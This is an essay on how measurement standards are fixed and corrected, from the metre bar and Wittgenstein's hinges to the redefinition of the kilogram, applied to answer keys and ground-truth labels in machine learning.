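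Salmon argues that "knowing how long something is" means different things for different purposes. Within the tribe's practice, looking at the stick is enough, and doubt arises only when an outsider asks for a higher standard that the tribe does not have. Maguire and Maguire (2018), in *On the Measurability*, report a blunter response from the philosopher William Pollock, who holds that measurement expresses only ratios between lengths, so there is no further fact about the stick for the caveman to be ignorant of. Pollock's response is simpler than Salmon's and explains just as well why nobody in the tribe would be troubled.

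### Diamond's defence of Wittgenstein

In "How Long Is the Standard Meter in Paris?" (2001), Cora Diamond rejects the argument, made by some of Wittgenstein's defenders, that the sentence about the bar is empty because nobody could verify it. Her own defence starts from another passage in the *Investigations*, in which someone claims to know how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. He has not said anything false, but he has not told anyone his height.

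Gustafsson, Kuusela and Mácha (2024), in *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein*, summarise her argument that Kripke presents something as a comparison when it is not one. "The table is as long as the bar" is a transitive use of the words because it compares the table with another object. "The bar is as long as this", said while pointing to the same bar, has the same grammar but is intransitive, because it compares the bar with nothing else. On her view, saying that the standard metre is one metre long is like putting a hand on one's head to show how tall one is. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Illusion of Intransitive Measurement*, adds that Kripke's way of fixing the reference of "one metre" has no substantive connection with real measuring, which consists of repeated comparisons.

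Kuusela's contribution to the same volume is closer to the distinction between claims and rules. According to the editors' introduction, he argues that people can use "S is one metre long at $t_0$" to lay down a definition or to make a claim, but not both in the same use. As a definition, the sentence is neither true nor false, and it is contingent only in the sense that someone could have chosen another stick. If people use it to make a claim, it is true or false, but they need evidence for it. On this account, Kripke took the contingency from one use and the a priori status from the other.

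Diamond's objection seems strong against "S is one metre long" when the speaker has no other measure of length, but weaker against "if someone had heated S, it would have been more than a metre long". The second sentence compares the length S would have had with the length it had, and anyone who works with hot metal would understand it.

### A heated bar

Suppose someone heats the platinum-iridium bar from 0 °C to 100 °C, making it about 0.9 mm longer. A table in another room was exactly twice as long as the cold bar and has not changed. How long are the bar and the table now?

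The answer depends on whether the definition uses the bar's length at every moment or its length at one moment. Let $L(x,t)$ be the length of object $x$ at time $t$, and $m(x,t)$ the number of metres we assign to it. The two definitions are:

$$m(x,t)=\frac{L(x,t)}{L(S,t)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad m(x,t)=\frac{L(x,t)}{L(S,t_0)}$$

With the left-hand formula, $m(S,t)$ is 1 at every temperature, and the table has shrunk to 2 / 1.0009, or about 1.998 metres. Mácha reads Wittgenstein's definition as saying that if the ratio between an object and the bar changes, people count it as a change in the object. Wittgenstein would presumably say that the bar has no length in metres rather than that its length is 1, but the result for the table is the same. With the right-hand formula, which is Kripke's, the bar is now 1.0009 metres long and the table is still 2 metres.

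The right-hand formula is closer to how people talk about hot metal. But once the bar is hot, it no longer has the length it had at $t_0$. Mácha objects that Kripke does not explain how people keep track of that earlier length. To keep track of it, they need other objects that they trust to have stayed the same.

Müller points out that they had them. He argues that the left-hand definition would have been useless to science, whatever the law said. He imagines the bar falling off a table and bending, so that it becomes 0.1% shorter. Under that definition, the distance from London to New York and the speed of sound would both increase. A two-metre pipe in a hardware shop would become longer than two metres, but it would still fit in the customer's car, because the car would have grown too.

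To guard against such accidents, the makers of both bars also made copies. The 1889 definition also specified the temperature of melting ice, so a hot bar was not the standard until it cooled. Metrologists (the scientists who maintain standards of measurement) eventually concluded from comparisons with the copies that the official bar had shrunk by 0.5 micrometres. Under the left-hand definition this would be impossible, because the bar would still be exactly one metre long, and London would be nearly three metres further from New York.

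| What defines the metre | Heated bar | Table | Could the cold bar turn out to have shrunk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar at every moment | 1 m, or no length in metres | 1.998 m | No |
| The bar's length at $t_0$ | 1.0009 m | 2 m | Yes, if other objects provide evidence |
| The bar at 0 °C, with copies as a check | 1.0009 m | 2 m | Yes, and it did |

Salmon gives the same answers as Kripke, because the two disagree only about how anyone knows that the bar was a metre long at $t_0$. Diamond's distinction also seems to allow for the discovery that the bar had shrunk. Laying the bar against a copy is a real comparison, in which people are measuring the bar.

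Müller does not think that the practice vindicates Kripke either, because he doubts that there was ever a suitable $t_0$. At the official ceremony on 22 June 1799, the makers presented a bar they knew was unfinished, which then went back to the workshop for nine months. There is also no report that anyone carried it in ice to keep it at the right temperature. But this weakens the metre as a historical example more than it weakens Kripke's distinction, because Kripke had asked his readers to suppose that the stick was the only standard.

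Maguire and Maguire think the bar owed its special status to its stability, so a more stable object could measure it. Their view fits the later history well.

### From the bar to the speed of light

In the 1790s French scientists defined the metre as one part in 40,000,000 of the Earth's circumference through the poles, surveyed the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona, and made the platinum bar to match their result. The circumference is about 40,008 kilometres, so by that definition the bar is about 0.2 mm too short. Governments kept the bar as it was and dropped the Earth from the definition.

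In 1960 the metre became 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of the orange-red light that krypton-86 emits. Since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The bar in Sèvres no longer defines the metre, so a laboratory can measure it and find that it is slightly more or less than a metre long.

The speed of light now defines the metre, as the bar once did. Before 1983, physicists measured the speed of light in metres per second and reported a margin of error. Now it is exactly 299,792,458 metres per second by definition, and an experiment that seemed to give another figure would show a fault in the rulers or the clocks. The same sentence can therefore change from a claim into a rule, a possibility Wittgenstein discussed in his last notes, *On Certainty*.

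Gustafsson argues that, on Diamond's reading, a new standard can be better than the old one even if a standard can't be wrong. This doesn't require a length fixed independently of people's practice. For example, people want comparisons that come out the same in different places and years, and light in a vacuum provides them more reliably than a bar that shrinks.

### Answer keys, readings and samples

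An answer key resembles the metre bar in one respect. If we score a key against itself, the accuracy is 100% whatever labels it contains, because $o_i = k_i$ for every item. Even a key that wrongly lists 114 as the answer to 48 + 76 gets full marks, so the score is no evidence that the labels are true.

The analogy between ground-truth labels and the standard metre mostly fails. People explained "metre" by reference to the metre bar, but nobody explains "melanoma" by reference to one entry in a dataset of skin photographs. A pathologist labels a lesion by examining tissue and applying criteria for melanoma that exist apart from the dataset. The label is therefore like a length that someone read off a ruler, and it can be wrong even if it is called the ground truth.

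A few labels do work as samples. Suppose a company's guidelines for marking hostile comments explain "hostile" mainly through ten worked examples, including "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", which is labelled "hostile". New annotators learn the category from these examples. If one of them insists that this comment is not hostile, she either has not grasped the category or would prefer a different one; she has not found an error in the guidelines. She is like someone who looks at the sealed sample in Paris and denies that it is sepia.

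The label has this authority only while people use it to explain the category. If the guidelines also contain a written definition that the comment does not meet, the example may be a mistake, and the company has to decide whether to keep the definition or the example. Many examples are only illustrations. A dermatology atlas may caption a photograph "melanoma" to teach students what melanomas look like, but if the biopsy found an ordinary mole, the editors will replace the photograph.

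The way a sample comment sounds can also change, much as the bar's length did when it got hot. Suppose that after five years people hear the sentence about voting as a friendly joke. If "hostile" means "as hostile as this comment sounds now", the category has changed with the example, and old labels no longer match new ones. If it means "as hostile as this comment sounded when we wrote the guidelines", the category has not changed, but the example no longer illustrates it and the company needs another. A company with only one example would find it hard to tell whether that comment had become milder or all the others had become harsher. With ten, it could compare them, as the metrologists did with their copies.

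## Judgements held fixed, and whether any is immune from revision

Metrologists compared the metre bar with copies, which they trusted to have kept their length, and discovered that the bar had shrunk. They could have checked the copies too, but only by trusting something else, such as the wavelength of light from a lamp. Every test seems to require holding some judgements fixed in order to find out about others. Wittgenstein spent much of his last eighteen months considering what, if anything, is special about the fixed ones.

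Wittgenstein was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to know for certain that he had two hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody seriously doubts such things. But he thought "know" was the wrong word, because people who know something can normally say how they found out, and Moore had never found out that he had hands.

Wittgenstein died in 1951 without revising the notes that became *On Certainty*. In the preface to a new edition (2025), Peter Hacker explains that the first editors selected the text from the last notebooks. One of them, Anscombe, left out whatever did not fit her idea of a self-contained treatise on certainty. That is probably one reason readers disagree so much about the book's central idea.

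### The riverbed and the hinges

In §94, Wittgenstein writes that he did not get his picture of the world by satisfying himself that it was correct. He inherited it, and he tells true from false against that background. He compares the picture to the bed of a river (§§96–99). Some sentences that look like ordinary factual claims have hardened into a channel for the claims that people still test. Over time, fluid claims can harden and hard ones can become fluid. The bank is partly rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, which the river washes away in one place and deposits in another.

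*On Certainty* §98 notes that people may test a sentence against experience at one time and use the same sentence as "a rule of testing" at another. An answer key can be used in both ways. On Monday a developer might score 200 systems against a key, taking its label "melanoma" as fixed. On Thursday an auditor might check that label against pathology reports, relying on the reports instead.

Wittgenstein introduces the hinges much later, in §§341–343, where he says that our questions and doubts depend on our exempting some propositions from doubt: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." As *River bed of Thoughts* (2023) points out, the hinge is a more rigid picture than the river. Wittgenstein also says that leaving some things undoubted is part of what it is to investigate anything, not a compromise forced on us by a shortage of time.

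Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, develops an argument that supports this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Every test relies on some judgements that it does not check. Someone who counts the books on a shelf relies on her eyes, her memory and the books' staying where they are.
2. She can check any of these, but the check will rely on further judgements that it does not check.
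3. So she will never reach a point at which she has checked everything.
4. So if a result counted only after a check of everything behind it, no result would ever count.

The argument shows that every test leaves some judgement unchecked, but not which judgement that has to be, and the answer can change with circumstances. A woman who looked down and could not see her hands would normally suspect her eyesight or the lighting. But if she were waking up after surgery on a badly injured hand, she would look to find out whether it was still there.

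We hold arithmetic fixed in nearly all circumstances. In one of Wright's examples, someone counts 13 satsumas and 7 bananas in a bowl that contains no other fruit, then counts all the fruit together and gets 21. We say that he miscounted or that somebody slipped in another piece of fruit, not that 13 + 7 = 21, even if we never find the mistake.

### Can a hinge be false?

Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024) answer this question differently in separate halves of *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*. Moyal-Sharrock thinks that hinges are rules, and that rules are neither true nor false. A man who reaches for his towel shows by reaching that he is certain it is there. On her view, his movement doesn't rest on a belief that could be wrong, and if he put the certainty into words, he would be stating a rule for thinking and talking. She relies on passages such as §494, in which Wittgenstein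 says that a proposition he cannot doubt without giving up all judgement has "the character of a rule".

Wittgenstein's examples of things that stood fast include "it isn't possible to get to the moon", and Apollo 11 landed there in 1969. Moyal-Sharrock says that such a hinge drops out like an obsolete rule and is not falsified. This seems strained, because the engineers had shown that people could get to the moon, and anyone who had been certain that they never could was wrong.

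Wright objects more generally that the players of a game can choose any rules they like only if the game has no further purpose that bad rules would frustrate. The purpose of enquiry is to find out what is true, so we can ask whether its rules help. For example, if an examining board made it a rule to trust one textbook, nobody could call the rule false, but the board might mark right answers wrong.

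Other philosophers take hinges to be ordinary propositions, true or false, that people accept without evidence. They disagree about which propositions these are and why it is reasonable to accept them.

Pritchard traces all hinges to a single certainty, that one's picture of the world is broadly right, which he calls the über hinge. "I have two hands" is a hinge because doubting it would threaten the whole picture. Nobody reasons their way to this certainty, so it is not knowledge, although he thinks calling it ignorance would be misleading. The main worry is relativism, since two people with very different pictures, neither reached by reasoning, may have no rational way to settle a dispute. Piedrahita argues in *Can Hinge Epistemology Close the Door on Epistemic Relativism?* that this is a problem for both Pritchard's account and Annalisa Coliva's.

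Coliva's *Which Hinge Epistemology between Animal, Biscopic, and Constitutivist?* defends a "constitutivist" view. Her hinges are very general, such as that there is an external world. On her view, accepting them is part of being rational, much as the rules of a game are part of the game without being moves in it. Pritchard objects that she has to give up a principle people use all the time, namely that anyone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it also knows the second. Someone who knows that there is a cup on the table can deduce that there is an external world, but on Coliva's account that person does not know this.

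Wright thinks that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if there is no evidence against it and any attempt to justify it would rely on other presuppositions that are no more secure. His proposal covers everyday presuppositions, such as "my eyes are working", and he hopes to extend it to the existence of the external world. The chief objection is that such an entitlement is no reason to think the presupposition true, and Wright admits that it has "no direct connection with the likelihood of its truth". He also worries that a version broad enough to cover the external world might entitle us to believe in God.

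Whatever its merits against scepticism, his account specifies when trust lapses, which users of answer keys need to know. A developer can reasonably rely on a key she has not checked until someone gives her a specific reason to doubt it.

All these accounts go by the name "hinge epistemology". Penelope Maddy, in *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, doubts that Wittgenstein himself held any such view.

### Agreement in judgements

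Perhaps people hold fixed whatever they agree on. In §242 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that people must agree in judgements as well as in definitions to communicate. He adds that what we call measuring is "partly determined by a certain constancy in results of ...". If people got a different number every time they laid the same ruler along the same table, they might have a definition of length, but we would not say that they were measuring anything.

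Definitions are not enough because people can apply the same definition in different ways. Kripke gave the best-known illustration in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke invents a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

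Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus. Her next sum is 48 + 76. The right answer is 124 if she has always meant plus by "+", and 5 if she has always meant quus, so the answer key that listed 114 is wrong either way. A sceptic can ask what makes it the case that she meant plus. If she replies that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting".

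On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the woman alone settles whether she means plus. Other people say she does because her answers agree with theirs often enough. Many philosophers reject both the conclusion and the reading, but the example shows that a written definition cannot specify its own application. Someone can always find an odd way to apply annotation guidelines, which are useful only because most people who train on them apply them in much the same way.

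Agreement on a judgement need not make it true. In §241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined critic asks Wittgenstein whether human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He answers that it is what people say that is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. Kripke likewise denied that "124 is the right answer" means that most people would give 124.

People must broadly agree across many cases for a word to have a shared meaning, but their agreement about one particular item is only evidence about that item. The German dermatologists whose majority vote missed about a third of the melanomas must still agree on many clear cases, or the word "melanoma" would be useless among them.

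### Quine and Carnap

The American logician W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that "no statement is immune to revision". He compared all our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to change something, but experience does not determine what. We can hold any statement true "come what may" if we change enough of the others. Quine counted the laws of logic among the statements we could revise. People had already proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which holds that for every statement, either it or its negation is true.

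On Quine's view, the man with the bowl of fruit could decide that 13 + 7 = 21. He would then have to give up or rework most of arithmetic, along with everything that builders and accountants do with it. Supposing that he miscounted requires far less revision. For Quine, arithmetic is fixed only in the sense that giving it up would require so many other changes.

Wright notes that this picture resembles the riverbed, and he objects that both pictures rest on a confusion of necessity with confidence. A mathematician may be unsure whether a proposed axiom is true and still be sure that, if it is true, it could not have been false. So asking whether any judgement is immune from revision can mean asking whether it could be false or whether people would ever give it up.

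In "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950), published a year before Quine's essay, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew a distinction that Quine rejected. Carnap separated questions inside a framework from questions about whether to adopt it. A framework is a way of speaking together with its rules for answering questions. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is a question inside the framework of numbers, and arithmetic answers it. "Are there really any numbers?" has no such answer if someone is asking about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought the only sensible question in that case was whether we should talk in terms of numbers, a practical choice that depends on how simple and useful that way of talking is.

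Quine replied that Carnap needed a boundary between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of the facts, and that nobody had managed to draw one. Without such a boundary, adopting a framework and revising a theory are the same sort of decision, and usefulness matters to both. Coliva raises a different difficulty in *Hinges, radical skepticism, relativism and alethic pluralism*. If every inquiry has hinges, then so does an inquiry into which framework to use, and nobody can conduct it without already holding some judgements fixed.

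Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson argued against Quine in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956) that even if people may give up any sentence, we can still ask whether they changed their minds about the facts or changed what the words mean. This seems right, at least for clear cases. The test for whether a changed label is a correction or an amendment needs much the same distinction, and it can still work if some cases fall in between.

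### A disputed boiling point

Suppose a chemistry exam asks for the boiling point of pure water at standard pressure, to one decimal place. The answer key gives 100.0 °C. A candidate who wrote 99.6 °C appeals.

The examiner first confirms that she read the candidate's handwriting correctly and that whoever made the key copied 100.0 correctly from the textbook. These are matters of fact, and she holds the textbook fixed while she settles them.

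The candidate then says that the textbook is wrong. Wittgenstein wrote in §600, quoted in the *Routledge Philosophy GuideBook to Wittgenstein and On Certainty*, that he trusted physics textbooks because he had no grounds for distrusting them, although he had only scattered evidence of how people produce them. The examiner now has a reason to look further. She consults tables of measurements and finds that water boils at 99.97 °C under a pressure of 101,325 pascals, or one atmosphere, and at 99.6 °C under 100,000 pascals, so each figure is right for one of the two pressures. This is also a question of fact, and she holds the tables fixed while she answers it.

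Only the meaning of "standard pressure" is still in question. The textbook uses one atmosphere, while the candidate's teacher used 100,000 pascals, which the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry has recommended since 1982.

| What the examiner asks | Hinges as rules | Revision at a price | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the key-maker copy 100.0 correctly? | A claim, which she tests while she relies on the textbook | A belief that she can give up at almost no cost | A question inside the framework |
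| Is the textbook's figure right? | A claim that she relied on before and now tests | A more costly belief, because other entries might be wrong too | A question inside the framework |
| What is "standard pressure"? | A rule, neither true nor false | One more statement that she can keep or drop | A choice between frameworks |

On the rule reading and on Carnap's view, the dispute stops being about a fact once it turns to the meaning of the term. Quine thinks there is no such point. On his view, the examiner could have kept the answer 100.0 at any stage by blaming the thermometers or by insisting on one atmosphere, and the choices would differ only in how much else the examiner had to revise.

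None of the three is quite right about this case. The syllabus may define "standard pressure", and the definition is a fact the examiner can look up. If it specifies 100,000 pascals, the answer key is wrong and the candidate should get the mark. The dispute stops being about a fact only if the syllabus has no definition and chemists use the term differently. The question is then flawed, and the examiners have to decide whether to accept both answers, void the question or choose a definition for next year. Carnap's description fits that decision well.

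Pritchard would say that the dispute was not about a hinge. He points to §613, in which Wittgenstein imagines that water over a gas flame freezes. Wittgenstein would be astonished, but he would leave the matter to the physicists. If he had to doubt whether the old friend in front of him was really that friend, however, the doubt would "drag everything with it". By that standard, we know the boiling point of water very well from experience, but it is not a hinge. The examiner's hinges are judgements such as "I am reading English".

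### Unquestioned and unquestionable

The examiner did not question the textbook's figure while she marked the other scripts, but one appeal was enough to make her check it. A judgement can be held fixed during marking and still be open to revision. People who defend an answer key sometimes point out, correctly, that a test needs some fixed standard, but then wrongly conclude that nobody can sensibly challenge this one.

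The mistake is one of logic. Let $F(j,t)$ mean that people hold judgement $j$ fixed during test $t$. Then

$$\forall t\,\exists j\;F(j,t) \quad\text{does not entail}\quad \exists j\,\forall t\;F(j,t).$$

In every test people hold some judgement fixed, but there may be no single judgement that they hold fixed in all tests. For example, a developer may hold an answer key fixed when she scores a model, and an auditor may later check that key against biopsy results, which he holds fixed instead. The developer did nothing wrong by relying on the key before the audit, unless she already had a reason to doubt it.

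Philosophers disagree about whether any judgement is completely beyond question. The best candidates are elementary logic and arithmetic. Moyal-Sharrock would say that people who claim to doubt them are only acting as if they do, and Quine that we could give them up, though doing so would be enormously disruptive to our other beliefs. An answer key is open to doubt on either view, because even if nobody can seriously doubt that 48 + 76 = 124, the key-maker may have added incorrectly or typed the wrong digits.

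An examining board may have good reason to refuse appeals after a certain date, since universities have to fill their places. The mark is then final, but the board can still correct the answer key before it uses the question again.

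## How measurement science sets and corrects its standards

The examiner who looked up the boiling point of water relied on tables of measurements, and whoever compiled the tables relied on thermometers. To check a thermometer, we need objects whose temperatures we already know, but to find out their temperatures we need a thermometer. Philosophers call this the coordination problem, because it concerns how people connect, or coordinate, a quantity such as temperature with a procedure for measuring it. The makers of an answer key have a similar problem whenever they can check a label only against other labels.

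### Mercury or oil?

Suppose someone fills one glass tube with mercury and another with oil. She marks the level of each liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. In a warm bath, the mercury might stand at 50 and the oil at 48. To learn which reading is right, she would have to know which liquid expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature, but she can't measure that without a thermometer she already trusts.

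The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands more evenly until people choose one as the standard. In the 1920s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held a similar view of length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. We assume that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. But a force that distorted every object equally would leave no trace, so nobody can verify the assumption. Reichenbach took it to be an arbitrary rule for using the words "equal in length", and so neither true nor false.

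Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, went further and defined each quantity by the operations that measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses would then strictly be two quantities. Likewise, melanoma diagnosed by biopsy and melanoma diagnosed by dermatologists' vote would be two properties, so a disagreement between their answer keys would not show an error in either. The usual objection is that this definition makes every procedure automatically reliable.

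Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, argues that choices of standard have been less arbitrary than Mach and Reichenbach thought. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) points to the mid-nineteenth-century decision to base temperature on the expansion of air, which followed experiments on how well thermometers with different fillings reproduced their results. The French physicist Victor Regnault did much of this work, using a test that requires no known temperatures. A bath has only one temperature at a time, so if two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagree in the same bath, at least one is wrong. Regnault found that they did disagree at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. The test can rule out a bad standard, but passing it doesn't prove that a standard is good, because all air thermometers might be wrong in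 the same way.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argues that nobody can settle what temperature is before settling what counts as measuring it, or the other way round. He accepts that this is circular but denies that the circle is vicious. In his view, people improve their answers to both questions together, and the process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions.

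### How boiling water became a fixed point

The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang traces how this process worked for temperature in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. The first step was to find fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, list early proposals, among them the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the heat of a healthy body. Boiling water was another, and became the usual upper point.

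Then people noticed that the boiling point of water varied. One thermometer from the 1750s has two marks for boiling water, "begins to boyle" at about 204 °F and "boyles vehemently" at 212 °F. In 1776 the Royal Society of London set up a committee to decide how to set the fixed points on thermometers. One of its members, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc, had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, then heated it to 112.2 °C before it boiled off explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and 101.2 °C in a glass one. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes repeating such experiments. Chang easily found differences of up to 3 °C between vessels, and water without dissolved air reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded.

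Chang notes the irony that thermometers calibrated on the assumption that water always boils at 100 °C showed that it does not. But this does not invalidate the result. Someone who moves a thermometer from water boiling in a metal pot to water boiling in a glass flask and sees the mercury rise has learned that the water in the flask is hotter, whatever the number on the scale. A slightly wrong scale would make the measured size of the difference only slightly wrong.

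Chang's companion page *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* gives several reasons why boiling water could still serve as a fixed point. The most extreme temperatures occurred before the water boiled, and the temperature fell once it was boiling steadily. In ordinary kitchens and workshops, water contains air and pots are slightly rough or dirty, which keeps the water from getting much hotter than 100 °C. The committee's main recommendation in 1777 was to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, because the steam's temperature hardly varied with the depth of the water or how fast it boiled.

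The committee had no agreed explanation for this. Henry Cavendish, its chairman, had a theory of why steam should leave the water at a constant temperature. De Luc doubted it, but proposed going ahead with the tests "without dwelling on causes". According to *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, another of Chang's pages, good confirmation came only in 1842, when François Marcet heated water to more than 105 °C and found the steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam can cool below the steam point without condensing if the air contains no dust, so the steam point had seemed fixed partly because the air in earlier experiments was dusty.

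Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they have not proved, use it to build better instruments and concepts, and use those to correct the standard. Each stage builds on the one before and serves some aim of inquiry, such as precision. For temperature, the stages were roughly these:

1. People judged hot and cold by touch.
2. They built thermoscopes, tubes of fluid without a numerical scale, and trusted them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter.
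3. They added numbers, with freezing and boiling water as fixed points.
4. They replaced boiling water with steam.

A thermoscope can correct the sense of touch, even though people first trusted it because it agreed with touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope shows the same level anywhere in the bowl. We trust it over the hands in this case because it agrees with them in most others, and because the two hands contradict each other. Chang says that a later standard should respect an earlier one but need not agree with it everywhere.

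Iteration does not guarantee improvement, because a community could keep adjusting its instruments until they agreed with a mistaken theory. Realists about measurement, who think that quantities have values independent of our methods, reply that when very different methods agree, the best explanation is that they are responding to the same facts. This argument seems convincing for temperature, where air, mercury and electrical thermometers work on different principles, but it would be less so if every thermometer had been copied from the same one.

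### The kilogram

A fixed point can be said to vary because "100 °C" was supposed to name one temperature, and water turned out to boil at several. The kilogram is a harder case. From 1889 to 2019, it was by definition the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, kept at Sèvres. When metrologists compared the prototype with its official copies, made of the same alloy, around 1990, most of the copies had gained mass relative to it, by roughly 50 micrograms on average over a century, or 50 parts in a billion.

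By this definition, a copy's mass in kilograms was the ratio of its mass to the prototype's at the time. If the ratio rose, the copy might have gained matter, the prototype might have lost some, or both might have changed by different amounts. Weighing one against the other gave only the ratio, so it couldn't show which had happened. If the ratio rose for many copies, a loss of mass by the prototype could explain every rise. But the copies were made of the same alloy as the prototype and treated similarly, so they could also have all gained mass from the same cause.

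| Statement in 1990 | Could it be false? |
|---|---|
| "The prototype has a mass of one kilogram." | No. The definition made it true, unless Wittgenstein was right that such sentences state nothing. |
| "This copy is 20 micrograms over a kilogram", from an old certificate | Yes. A new weighing could show that the figure was wrong or out of date. |
| "This copy has gained 50 micrograms." | Yes, if someone weighed it badly. If not, it was true even if the copy had not gained a single atom. |
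| "The prototype has lost matter since 1889." | Yes, but weighing it against the copies could not settle the question. |

As with the metre bar, metrologists could conclude that the kilogram prototype was a poor standard without finding a false statement about it. In 2019 the kilogram was redefined by fixing the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Laboratories can apply this definition by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force or by calculating the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Before the change, metrologists wanted at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, to agree closely on the constant's value.

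When metrologists redefined the kilogram in terms of the Planck constant, they chose the constant's exact value so that the international prototype would still have a mass of one kilogram, to within about 10 micrograms, on the day of the change. Since then, laboratories have been able to weigh the prototype like any other object.

This was an amendment rather than a correction, because the old definition had not been false. But evidence about the cylinders prompted it. The rule of thumb that evidence leads to corrections and purposes lead to amendments therefore needs a qualification, since evidence can also lead to an amendment by showing that a rule serves its purpose badly.

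The definition of the second may soon change too. Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?* (2025) reports that newer atomic clocks outperform the caesium clocks that define the second, and that an international task force has published criteria for a new definition. One criterion is that at least three different clocks at different institutions measure the new standard. The article says that until the second is redefined, "nothing can truly be a more accurate second". This is true of the definition, but any particular caesium clock can still deviate from it.

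### Accuracy without known true values

The second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from a caesium-133 atom. The definition is for an atom undisturbed by magnetic fields, gravity, heat or other atoms, and no laboratory has such an atom. Tal therefore argues in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011) that calling something a measurement standard does not make it perfectly accurate. More than a dozen clocks around the world serve as primary standards, and they tick at slightly different rates, so metrologists would contradict themselves if they treated every clock as exactly right.

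Metrologists build a mathematical model of each clock and use it to work out how far the clock departs from the ideal. For example, collisions between caesium atoms shift the frequency. Metrologists vary the density of the atoms, see how the frequency changes, and calculate what it would be at zero density. This correction has its own uncertainty, which they include in the clock's total uncertainty.

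On Tal's account, all measurement works this way. The number on a display is an indication, which is a fact about the instrument. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object, which someone infers from the indication using an idealised model of the instrument and its surroundings. The same indication can support different outcomes under different models.

An ordinary laboratory thermometer illustrates the vocabulary:

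- **Calibration** means comparing the thermometer with a standard whose values people take as known, and working out how to get from its readings to temperatures. If it shows 37.5 °C when the standard is at 37.4 °C, the laboratory subtracts 0.1 °C from readings near there.
- **Traceability** is the unbroken chain of such comparisons from the thermometer back to the definition of the unit, with an uncertainty at every link.
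- An **uncertainty budget** is a list of everything that might make the result wrong, with an estimated size for each item. Suppose the calibration contributes 0.02 °C, unevenness in the bath 0.02 °C and the display 0.01 °C. If these are independent, the total is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2+0.01^2}=0.03$ °C.

Suppose this laboratory reports 37.12 ± 0.03 °C for a bath, and another laboratory reports 37.20 ± 0.02 °C. A common test of whether two results $x_1$ and $x_2$, with uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, are compatible is

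$$|x_1-x_2|\le 2\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}$$

The right-hand side is about 0.07 °C and the difference is 0.08 °C, so the results fail the test and the discrepancy needs explaining. One laboratory may have left a source of error out of its uncertainty budget. Or one may have measured the top of the bath and the other the bottom, in which case both could be right. Tal's dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), argues that deciding between an error and a difference in what people measured always depends on modelling assumptions, not on the readings alone.

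If the results had agreed, each would have supported the other, although nobody knew the true temperature. Metrologists largely judge accuracy this way. The test depends on how well laboratories estimate their uncertainties, because a laboratory that reports ±10 °C will agree with almost everyone. Shared errors are a more serious problem, because inaccurate measurements with a common bias can converge on a wrong value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Agreement therefore counts for more if the methods have different weaknesses.

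Tal's account fits atomic clocks better than it fits the early steam point. Cavendish and De Luc had no model that they both accepted, but their fixed point worked. They arguably had a crude model that at least included air pressure, but the case still suggests that people can find a good standard before they can explain why it is good.

### When the label is true but answers another question

When metrologists calibrate an ordinary clock against a primary one, they account for the primary clock's known biases and uncertainties. If they judged the ordinary clock only by how closely it reproduced the primary clock's rate, they would count the primary clock's bias as accuracy.

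In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that machine learning usually lacks this precaution. Developers judge a model's accuracy by how closely it matches the labels, but even true labels may describe something other than what the model's users need to know. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

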